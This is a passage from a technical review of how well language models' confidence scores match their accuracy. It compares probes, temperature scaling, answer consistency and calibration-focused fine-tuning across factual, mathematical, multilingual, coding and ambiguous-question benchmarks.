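| TriviaQA (training dataset) | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.045 | 0.398 |

On the three other factual datasets, the probe was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Raw stated confidence is a weak baseline, however, because nobody had fitted it to grades. Xi and colleagues also rescaled it with isotonic regression on TriviaQA, which cut its ECE there to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. But the probe transferred better, with an average ECE of 0.056 on the three other factual datasets, compared with 0.274 for the rescaled confidence.

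The probe's ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA is less impressive than it looks, because it is larger than the model's accuracy there. The probe's average confidence could have been about twice that accuracy.

The EntityQuestions result is more surprising, because accuracy fell by 46 points but the probe's calibration did not get worse. This can happen when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a probe correctly gives a score of 0.9 to answers about familiar subjects and 0.1 to answers about obscure ones. If 80% of the training questions are about familiar subjects, the model's accuracy in training is 74%. If only 20% of the new questions are about familiar subjects, its accuracy falls to 26%. Answers with a score of 0.9 are still right 90% of the time, so the probe needs no correction. The base-rate offset from the discussion of probe faults would wrongly lower the 0.9 to 0.53.

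An offset is appropriate when answers with the same score have become more or less likely to be right. Overall accuracy can also change because the mix of questions has changed. Grading a sample of new answers and comparing their accuracy with their scores can distinguish the two cases.

### Why some transfers fail

Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors on multiple-choice MMLU and tested them on the open-ended version, and vice versa. Moving from multiple choice to open-ended answers was harder, and the probe did not generalise well in that direction. The calibration-tuned models did generalise, and those trained only on multiple choice even did better on open-ended answers than a probe trained on open-ended answers. They also performed about equally well across broad subject areas, although their training data contained almost no social science.

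The TriviaQA probe was no longer well calibrated on MATH-500, a different kind of task, but it still ranked answers far better than stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.638. Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because it was high for almost every answer and the model is nearly always right on this dataset. The probe would be better for deciding which solutions to check, but its scores would need refitting before they could be used as probabilities.

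The base rate does not explain these results well as a whole. MATH-500 had the smallest change in accuracy from TriviaQA, about 21 points, but by far the largest ECE. SimpleQA had the largest change, 66 points, but its ECE was about a fifth of MATH-500's.

The choice of layer probably contributed to the format failure, since Kapoor and colleagues' probe used the last layer, where probes tend to transfer worse. But layer choice can't explain the MATH-500 result, because the same probe at the same middle layer did well on EntityQuestions.

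The models were also released about two years apart. LLaMA-2 and the original Mistral 7B answered directly, while Qwen3-14B reasoned first, so its hidden states could encode uncertainty from that reasoning. Reasoning isn't essential for transfer, since the question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also transferred between knowledge datasets. The two studies differ in layer, model and task, so it is unclear whether newer models have more transferable signals for other reasons.

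The results best fit the idea that probes carry over less well to tasks further from their training task. The TriviaQA probe kept most of its calibration on short factual questions and lost it on mathematics. The MMLU probe had an intermediate result when Xi and colleagues tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has similar questions but ten options. Its ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089, and its AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.828. This idea of distance is loose, however, and nobody could have used it to predict an ECE of 0.398.

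### One correctness signal or several

One possible reason probes fail on distant tasks is that models represent correctness differently for different tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, error-detecting probes generalised between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between tasks that need different skills. The paper concludes that models encode truthfulness in several ways.

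Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for the geometry behind this. For each of $N$ questions $Q_i$, they compared the hidden state after the correct answer $A_i$ with the average hidden state after the incorrect answers $w$ in a set $W_i$:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(Q_i, A_i) - \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i} h(Q_i, w)\right]$$

The researchers first scaled every hidden state to length 1. About 50 questions were enough to find the direction $d$, which they also scaled to length 1. A candidate answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with $d$. Every question contributes both right and wrong answers, so $d$ can't rely on question difficulty as an ordinary probe can.

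The paper argues that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's outputs reflect. On knowledge questions, choosing the answer with the highest score beat choosing the most probable text by up to 32 points across five models.

A weak baseline probably explains much of this gain. The baseline scored each option by the length-adjusted probability of its wording, which is a poor guide to correctness. With this method, Qwen-2.5-7B got only 48% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, far below its accuracy when choosing between lettered options. The gain therefore does not show that the hidden states hold more information than the model's best output score.

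The evidence that directions differ between tasks does not depend on that baseline. In most of the models, the direction for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, was nearly at right angles to the directions for knowledge questions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarities between the directions for ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were all 0.10 or lower. Gemma-2-2B was a partial exception, with a similarity of 0.30 between ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

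Tasks may share a signal even when their probe directions have low similarity. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU biology directions had a similarity below 0.16, yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on MMLU biology by 20.4 points over the baseline, while the direction fitted to MMLU itself gave no improvement. The MMLU direction came from a validation set of only 10 to 30 questions, and noise in a sample that small pushes estimated directions towards right angles. Comparing directions fitted to two halves of the same dataset would show how much of the separation is due to noise.

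Armstrong and colleagues also tried the ARC direction on free-text answers. A model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, and they used the direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer, even though at least one of the five was right 46.7% of the time. They attribute the lack of improvement to the difference between short, uniform options and free text. But Xi and colleagues' probe had the same difficulty after training on the model's own answers, so matching the format might not be enough.

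### Probes in other languages

Translating a question changes its wording but barely changes its subject or the skill it requires. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it to five other languages without any new grades. The probe used a weighted average of all the layers, with learned weights. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of translated open-ended questions, for French and three of the other languages. The fourth column is the AUROC of a probe trained on the tested language.

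| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, same-language probe | ECE after the answer | ECE before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Both AUROC columns are for probes at the last token of the answer. In Spanish, which is closely related to French, the French probe ranked answers almost as well as a Spanish one. It lost eight or nine points of AUROC in English and Polish. Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking generally got worse with linguistic distance, though here the French probe did slightly better in Polish than in English.

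Calibration followed a different pattern, which they attribute mainly to differences in the model's accuracy between languages. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because it was 18% in both French and Spanish, while the ECE after the answer was 0.12 in French and 0.20 in Spanish. The hidden states at the end of Spanish answers must differ in a way that changes the probe's scores without changing their order much.

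The probe at the last token of the question had a steadier ECE but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 in Spanish. Neither position gave a well-calibrated probe. A baseline that used only the model's accuracy on the training questions had an average ECE of 0.04 across the languages and an AUROC of 0.5. The French probe had an ECE of 0.12 even on French, so it probably needed rescaling before being used on other languages.

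The learned weights favoured the middle layers, where the researchers also saw the representations of different languages overlap. Middle layers also worked best for Xi and colleagues. The overlap suggests this may be because middle layers depend less on the exact wording of a question or answer.

Grading adds some uncertainty to the comparison between languages. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers and agreed with human labels on 90.3% of a checked sample. Agreement was lowest in Japanese, where the grader mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. These errors make the tested model look less accurate than it is, so even a well-calibrated probe would appear overconfident in Japanese.

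## Long answers, code and answers that are partly right

A short factual answer is either right or wrong, so its confidence score can be the probability that it is right. A paragraph, derivation or program can be partly right, so its score could mean the probability that the whole answer is right, the probability that a typical claim in it is right, or the fraction of it that is right. Temperature scaling and probes can predict any of these, but a score fitted to one will look badly calibrated when measured against another.

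### Four claims right out of five

Suppose a model writes a paragraph with five factual claims, four of them right, and gives the paragraph a confidence of 0.8. A second method scores each claim separately, giving 0.9 to each right claim and 0.4 to the wrong one. The table shows the Brier loss of both methods under three ways of grading.

| What receives a grade | Grade | Loss, one score of 0.8 | Score built from the claim scores | Loss |
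|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 0 | 0.64 | 0.26 (their product) | 0.07 |
| Each claim | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.04 |
| The fraction correct | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 (their average) | 0 |

The single score is perfect as an estimate of the fraction correct and very poor as an estimate of whether the whole paragraph is right. For a score $s$ and a fraction correct $f$, the average loss over the claims is

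$$(s-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The second term is 0.16 here. No single score can remove it, because a single score can't show which claim is wrong.

Temperature scaling and logistic regression can both be fitted to fractional grades, because the NLL formula accepts a grade of 0.8 in place of 0 or 1. The resulting score estimates roughly how much of an answer is correct. It is unsuitable for a dosage calculation, where one mistake makes the whole answer unusable.

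Multiplying claim scores gives the probability that the whole answer is right only if the errors are independent. If an answer has five claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, there is a 33% chance that all five are right. But if six in ten five-claim answers are entirely right, and each claim in the other four has an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance of a fully correct answer is 61%, even though 80% of claims are still right on average.

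Errors in real long answers cluster. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tracks the correctness of each piece of a long answer. When 15% of the earlier pieces were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. The error rate over the whole answer mattered roughly twice as much as the rate over the last ten pieces. Some of this clustering must come from hard questions, which produce errors throughout, so it does not prove that one mistake causes the next. Whatever the cause, a temperature fitted to pooled claims gives two claims with the same raw score the same confidence, even if one follows a string of errors. A probe at the end of each claim might do better, since the hidden state there depends on all the preceding text, but it would need grades for individual claims.

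Those grades are hard to get. The number of claims depends on who splits the answer. If four of five claims are right, dividing one of the right claims into four smaller ones raises the fraction correct from 0.80 to 0.875. Some claims are also hard to grade as simply right or wrong, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a middle label for neutral or uncertain ones, with a target confidence of about 0.5. Grading mistakes also add up. If a grader judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, it will mark every claim in a perfect five-claim answer as right only 77% of the time.

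Sampling has a similar problem. If two samples agree on each of five points with probability 0.8, they agree on all five only about a third of the time. Grouping whole paragraphs by meaning therefore produces many small groups and low confidence, even when the samples mostly agree. One could instead count how many other samples support each claim, but this requires many more comparisons.

### 685,000 long scientific answers

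Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, avoided most of the grading problem by choosing questions that need long reasoning but end in an answer a program can check. Their seven datasets range from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA. They dropped claim-level scoring after internal tests in which one answer often produced tens or hundreds of trivial claims, each needing its own check.

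For multiple-choice questions, the model saw one option at a time and reasoned about whether that option was correct. Each model gave ten responses to each of the four options on 250 questions, or 10,000 responses per dataset. Twelve open-weight models produced the total of 685,000 responses. A separate test of option-letter probabilities covered up to 20 models, including base versions.

The researchers applied four methods to the same saved responses:

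- **Verbalized confidence.** Models kept repeating a few high numbers. For instruction-tuned models, the numbers had no visible relationship with accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest datasets.
- **P(True).** Many models gave nearly every response a score close to 1.
- **Claim-conditioned probability.** This method checks each token against the model's likeliest alternatives, using an entailment model to tell which ones would change the meaning, and multiplies the resulting confidences. Over long responses the product shrinks to almost nothing.
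- **Answer consistency.** The score is the share of the ten responses that reach the same conclusion, which is semantic confidence applied to the final answer. It was the only method with good calibration.

The last result is encouraging because Nakkiran and colleagues had found that instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning could both break semantic calibration. But scoring each option as a separate judgement makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Suppose a model accepts exactly one of four options per question, and on half the questions it picks the same wrong option every time. On those questions it misjudges that option and the right one, but judges the other two correctly. If it always answers the remaining questions correctly, it is right on 50% of questions but 75% of judgements. Its consistency score is 1 throughout, so measuring by judgement halves its apparent overconfidence.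 The arithmetic datasets don't have this problem.

The summary measure can also give a high score to poorly calibrated confidences. Müller and colleagues correlate the confidence of each bin with its accuracy and count every non-empty bin equally. Bins at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would correlate perfectly, although confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.5 in each. Their calibration plots show the size of this gap, so they are better evidence for answer consistency.

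The benchmark therefore supports sampling for long derivations with a short final answer. It provides little evidence about essays, which have no final answer to compare. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since ten responses of average length on GPQA use about 24,000 tokens.

### What extreme probabilities leave for a temperature

In the test of letter probabilities, many instruction-tuned models consistently put nearly all their probability on one option, which Müller and colleagues call polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral picked an option early and had equally extreme probabilities, while the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models compared several options and kept a wider spread. The researchers suspect differences in training, but the training details are not public.

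They argue that temperature scaling cannot repair polarized scores because the remaining differences between logits are mostly noise, but they did not fit a temperature to check. Whether they are right depends on whether the order of the scores still carries information, which is easy to miss when every score rounds to 1.00. For example, at $T = 5$, yes/no scores of 0.99999 and 0.999 become 0.91 and 0.80. The temperature has recovered a useful distinction if answers with the higher score are right more often; otherwise it has only lowered the average score.

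Lowering a model's average confidence can be enough to remove most of its calibration error. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is also in the benchmark. Its letter probabilities on MMLU were badly overconfident, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression each reduced the error substantially. The claim that a temperature can't help is therefore too strong for calibration. It may hold for discrimination, which AUROC would test. Müller and colleagues calculated AUROC but did not use it to judge the methods.

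A probe doesn't use the final softmax and may still find a signal when the output probabilities are nearly constant. It needs training on similar problems, since a probe trained on trivia was badly calibrated on MATH-500.

### When models agree on the wrong answer

Answer consistency did much worse in the tests of Wang and colleagues, whose held-out method for measuring it was described earlier. They drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models and had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning. The questions came from SimpleQA, PopQA (facts about obscure people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert-level questions). They have short answers but are much harder for the models. The table gives the ECE of verbalized confidence and of held-out semantic confidence on two of the three datasets.

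| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Verbalized | Semantic | HLE accuracy | Verbalized | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.515 | 0.179 | 10% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.203 | 0.345 | 21% | 0.456 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.377 | 0.172 | 15% | 0.792 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.606 | 0.349 | 7% | 0.732 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.602 | 0.512 | 5% | 0.814 | 0.675 |

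Semantic confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The errors are still very large, and more samples would not fix them. Measuring the share on held-out samples lowered ECE by less than 0.02 in every case. The rest of the error comes from models repeating the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common SimpleQA answer 84% of the time on average but was right on 48% of the questions.

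Wang and colleagues designed the framework to measure calibration and did not test any post-hoc correction. In their table, Mistral Large had an average confidence of about 0.73 on HLE and an accuracy of 5%. Even an infinite temperature, which would move every score to 0.5, would leave an ECE of about 0.45, so the scores would need an offset.

A temperature can do more if it acts on the shares of all the groups instead of the top group's log-odds. If one group has a share of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, $T = 2$ lowers the top share to 0.38. But when all 50 samples agree, the only group's share stays at 1 at every temperature, so temperature can't lower the confidence of unanimous wrong answers, which need correcting most. Wang and colleagues suggest combining agreement with a separate signal about accuracy. Such a signal could come from an open-weight model trained to score the commercial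 model's answers.

### Sixty-two programs

Code is long but easy to grade, because a program either passes a set of tests or doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues asked three models to solve 62 easy problems in Python from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. They compared P(True) with calibration tuning. Neither the tuning data nor the data for fitting the temperature contained code. The table's last column, which is not from their study, gives the ECE of assigning a confidence of 0.5 every time.

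| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, tuned | ECE, P(True) | ECE, tuned | ECE, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.468 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.226 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.290 |

Tuning raised AUROC for all three models, which suggests that its benefit partly carries over to a very different task. The LLaMA-2-7B result adds almost nothing to that evidence, because the model solved only two problems. Its AUROC depends on where those two programs fall in the ranking and has a standard error of about 0.19. Mistral-7B solved 17 problems, which gives standard errors of about 0.06 to 0.08.

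Tuning improved ECE only for Mistral-7B, from 0.702 to 0.214, and even then the tuned score is barely better calibrated than a constant score of 0.5. For the other two models, tuning made ECE slightly worse.

None of these scores was well calibrated after temperature scaling. Mistral-7B's P(True) must still have averaged about 0.98, although nearly three quarters of the programs failed. A temperature fitted on code would have helped, but all three models solved far fewer than half the problems, so correcting the scores would also have required an offset. Fitting an offset requires graded programs from the new task, which are easy to get by running tests.

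Probes trained on code, like the question-only probe described earlier, are also a reasonable choice here. The share of tests passed is a less natural target than the share of correct claims, because a program with one serious bug may pass most of its tests and still be useless.

Kapoor and colleagues limit their method to factual questions and warn that its confidence estimates could mislead in other generative uses. The coding results illustrate this risk.

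### Questions with more than one reading

The right answer to "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" could be Spain (women's football), Australia (men's cricket) or South Africa (men's rugby). Suppose a model answers "Spain" and is 95% sure of the football result, and 60% of the people asking mean football. If the grader accepts a correct answer to any reading, the right confidence is 0.95. If the grader goes by what the person meant, it is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. No correction can satisfy both graders, so the grading rule has to be chosen before the correction is fitted.

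Semantic confidence can be too high or too low. A model that always assumes football has a confidence of 1. One that names the three countries equally often has a confidence of only 0.33, even though a lenient grader would accept every answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses prompts that suit such questions better. In one, the model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. In another, a version of P(True), the model sees the other candidates while it judges one of them.

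Nikas and colleagues looked for ambiguity in the hidden states. They used 907 pairs of sentences, each an ambiguous sentence and a clearer rewrite, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". For each of four kinds of ambiguity, the direction is the average difference between the two hidden states:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i^{\text{ambiguous}}) - h(x_i^{\text{clear}})\right]$$

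The calculation uses no answers or grades, so this is not a correctness probe. The researchers used the directions for steering, which adds $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs, and for DART, a form of LoRA fine-tuning that penalizes changes to the hidden state outside the ambiguity directions.

They tested both on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous. They used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as the confidence. The table shows a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, and F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference.

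| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on 5,000 questions from the same dataset. The ambiguity directions lowered the error further, but the answers matched the references less well than with ordinary LoRA. The figures combine ambiguous and clear questions, so it's unclear whether confidence fell on the ambiguous ones in particular.

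The case for steering is weaker still. Steering did not consistently beat adding random directions, and once the researchers rescaled the scores with standard corrections, it kept its advantage in only one of seven models. In one worrying example, the steered model still gave the right birth year for the current Dalai Lama but lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5. Its explanation of the supposed ambiguity cited a nonexistent successor born in 1965.

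Temperature scaling does little to account for ambiguity, because it gives an ambiguous question and a clear one the same confidence whenever their raw scores match. A probe at least has access to information that distinguishes them. An obvious experiment, which Nikas and colleagues did not try, is to measure how far each question's hidden state lies along $v$, add that number as an input to a correctness predictor that doesn't already use the hidden states, and see whether AUROC rises.

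Questions with no known answer are a related case. Kapoor and colleagues tested their tuned models on SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The models were well calibrated on the answerable ones and gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than P(True) did. A low score is a useful warning, but the user can't tell from it whether to look the answer up, rephrase the question or give up.

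## Training methods that replace after-the-fact correction

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train the answering model itself so that its stated confidence, or the probabilities it assigns, need less correction afterwards. They improve most clearly on temperature scaling when the questions differ from those used for fitting. When graded questions like the test questions are available, temperature scaling often reaches a similar ECE. Some of the papers compare against only a weak version of temperature scaling or omit it.

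### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

A probe is no use to someone who sees only a model's text. Xi and colleagues therefore used their TriviaQA probe to prepare training data, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation:

1. Sample 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question. Each contains reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence from 1 to 100.
2. Score every response with the probe.
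3. Overwrite the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the number appears in the reasoning.
4. Have another language model discard responses whose wording no longer fits, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
5. Fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one response, Qwen3-14B gave York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scored the response 0.665, so the copy used for training kept York but changed both mentions of 85 to 66. The method trains the model to adjust its stated confidence without correcting its answers.

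Preparing the data requires access to the model's weights and hidden states, plus about 10,000 graded answers for the probe, but using the finished model requires neither the access nor the graded answers. In a question-level variant, each of the 20 responses to a question gets the average of all 20 probe scores.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. Every method learned from TriviaQA only, and the last two columns average EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

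| Confidence score | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 | 0.715 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on sampled accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Self-distillation | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Self-distillation, question-level | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
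| The original model's probe | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.815 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression calibrated the original scores as well as retraining did. On the other datasets, self-distillation had less than half the error of either correction and also improved the ranking. Overwriting the numbers caused the change in calibration. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of responses without overwriting the numbers, the ECE on the other datasets stayed at 0.522.

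However, the retrained model had about twice the ECE of its teacher, the probe, on unfamiliar datasets, so the probe is the better choice for anyone who can read the hidden states.

The comparison with ConfTuner also leaves some doubt about whether the probe is necessary. ConfTuner trains the final confidence number directly on right-or-wrong grades, using a form of the Brier score. It ranked unfamiliar answers better than self-distillation and had a slightly better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.141 for the question-level variant. But it was less consistent. About 22% of responses also mention a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for self-distillation. Xi and colleagues trained ConfTuner only once, against three runs for their own method, so the small differences between the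 two are weak evidence that either is better.

A simpler training label would be sampled accuracy, the share of a question's 20 responses that were right. Xi and colleagues found that it estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe does, yet training on it produced a worse model. To find out why, they combined the ranking of questions from one set of labels with the values from the other. Labels with the probe's ranking and sampled accuracy's values lowered the ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.227 to 0.145, while the opposite combination left it at 0.233. Their explanation is that the probe's ranking reflects something in the model's hidden states that the new model can learn to recognise, while some of the variation in sampled accuracy is not reflected there and can only be memorised question by question.

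The retrained model also inherits the probe's high confidence in wrong answers that the model gives consistently. When Xi and colleagues repeated the method on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.023, but confidence in such answers still averaged at least 0.65.

### Fine-tuning on the correct option

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that training on human preferences teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one response, and that this carries over to multiple choice. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on 3,000 questions with known answers.

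Despite the method's name, the loss in its main version is just the ordinary NLL of the correct letter. Xiao and colleagues also designed a term that sorts questions into confidence bins and pulls each confidence towards its bin's accuracy, but they left it out of this version because it made little difference. They use it in a second version, which also trains on the text of the questions.

The table compares the main version with temperature scaling. The first three columns cover questions similar to those used in training, and the last three cover ARC-Challenge.

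| Model | Raw ECE | Temperature | Fine-tuned | Raw ECE, ARC | Temperature, ARC | Fine-tuned, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning performed best for all four models on familiar questions and was clearly best for two of the four on ARC. It also raised accuracy slightly, which temperature scaling can't do.

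The temperature baseline looks weak, though. Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later fitted temperatures for these four models on a similar mix of questions. Their temperature scaling gave Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B an ECE of 0.022, about the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.024 and far below the 0.113 in the table.

The second version raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B from 62% to 83% on questions like the training ones, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC. Three thousand training questions seem too few to teach the model that much medicine and general knowledge. Some overlap between the training and test questions would explain the pattern, and a check for duplicates would show whether there was any.

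Xiao and colleagues explain this version's higher calibration error with a theory that a model can no longer be perfectly calibrated once its accuracy passes some threshold. This can't be a hard limit on calibrating the confidence in the chosen option, because giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy brings that ECE to zero at any accuracy. The threshold is also unknown for any real model.

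### Learning the weights and the temperature together

Jin and colleagues proposed CALM after finding that temperatures fitted on Alpaca could make calibration worse on multiple-choice questions. CALM replaces the single temperature with a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, and trains these together with the model's weights. The adjusted logit of token $k$ is

$$z_k' = \frac{z_k}{\tau_k} + b_k$$

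The optimisation has two levels. The lower level fits the weights by minimising the usual NLL of the correct tokens, given the current adjustments. The upper level sets the adjustments to maximise the entropy of the predictions on held-out questions, which spreads the probabilities out. Because solving the lower problem completely before every upper step would take far too much computation, CALM runs a few ordinary training steps to estimate how low the loss could go. It then moves the weights and adjustments towards higher entropy, correcting the step if it would take the model too far from that lower loss.

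The upper level lowers the model's confidence by raising entropy, without using correct answers or measuring calibration. This helps an overconfident model but would harm an underconfident one. Only the lower level and the choice of settings stop confidence from falling too far. Jin and colleagues chose the settings by searching for the lowest ECE, so the full procedure still needs graded questions.

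One version of CALM was trained on multiple-choice questions similar to those in the test, and another was trained on Alpaca. Calibration-aware fine-tuning was also re-tested. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Raw | Temperature, matching data | Calibration-aware fine-tuning, matching data | CALM, matching data | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
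| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.082 |

When trained only on Alpaca, CALM calibrated three of the four models better than a temperature fitted on Alpaca did. However, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. With matching data, a single fitted temperature calibrated every model better than CALM did.

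Oddly, for Llama and Mistral, CALM was much better calibrated after training on Alpaca than after training on the kind of question used in the test. Learning to pick the correct letter probably made these models more certain, and the entropy term did not fully offset this increase.

The same effect may explain why calibration-aware fine-tuning did badly in the re-test, with an ECE near 0.24 where Xiao and colleagues had reported 0.024 to 0.065. The re-test raised Vicuna's accuracy by almost 12 points and the original by about one, so the re-test must have trained the model much harder. It also gave half the weight in the loss to a calibration term that the original left out. Whatever the cause, the method's ECE can change so much between implementations that it needs checking on held-out questions before anyone relies on it.

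For free-text answers, Jin and colleagues trained CALM on PopQA and measured semantic confidence on TriviaQA. Average ECE across the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067, with nearly all the improvement in Vicuna and Mistral. They did not compare these results with temperature scaling, although the obvious alternative is to fit a token-level temperature before sampling, as Lamb and colleagues did.

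### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Base models are often better calibrated than the instruction-tuned models made from them. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as a reference, which requires no graded answers. In re-evaluation, the simpler of its two methods, the tuned model still writes the answer. The method then passes that answer through the base model and averages the probabilities the base model gives to the answer's tokens.

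Re-evaluation means keeping a second model in memory and running it on every answer. The second method avoids this by learning a linear map from the tuned model's final hidden state $h$ to the base model's state at the same token:

$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert W h_t + b - h_t^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

At test time, the base model's output layer converts the mapped state into token probabilities. Like a probe, the map reads frozen hidden states, but it is trained to predict another model's state rather than whether an answer is correct. Training therefore requires questions but no reference answers.

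The table gives ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The raw score is the average token probability for free text, and the temperature is fitted to grades from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Raw | Re-evaluation | Projection | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
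| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the ungraded reference was nearly as good as the graded one. On the other three datasets, both versions of BaseCal removed only about half the calibration error. An ECE of 0.25 is too high to treat the score as a probability.

Tan and colleagues argue that BaseCal transfers to new questions better than temperature scaling. For Llama, training BaseCal's projection on one free-text dataset and testing it on another left the average ECE unchanged at about 0.20, while doing the same with a temperature raised it by 0.089. But the temperature's average ECE over the four free-text datasets was only 0.063 before the transfer, so it would be about 0.15 afterward. On these figures, a temperature fitted on a different dataset still beat the label-free projection, though less consistently across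 datasets.

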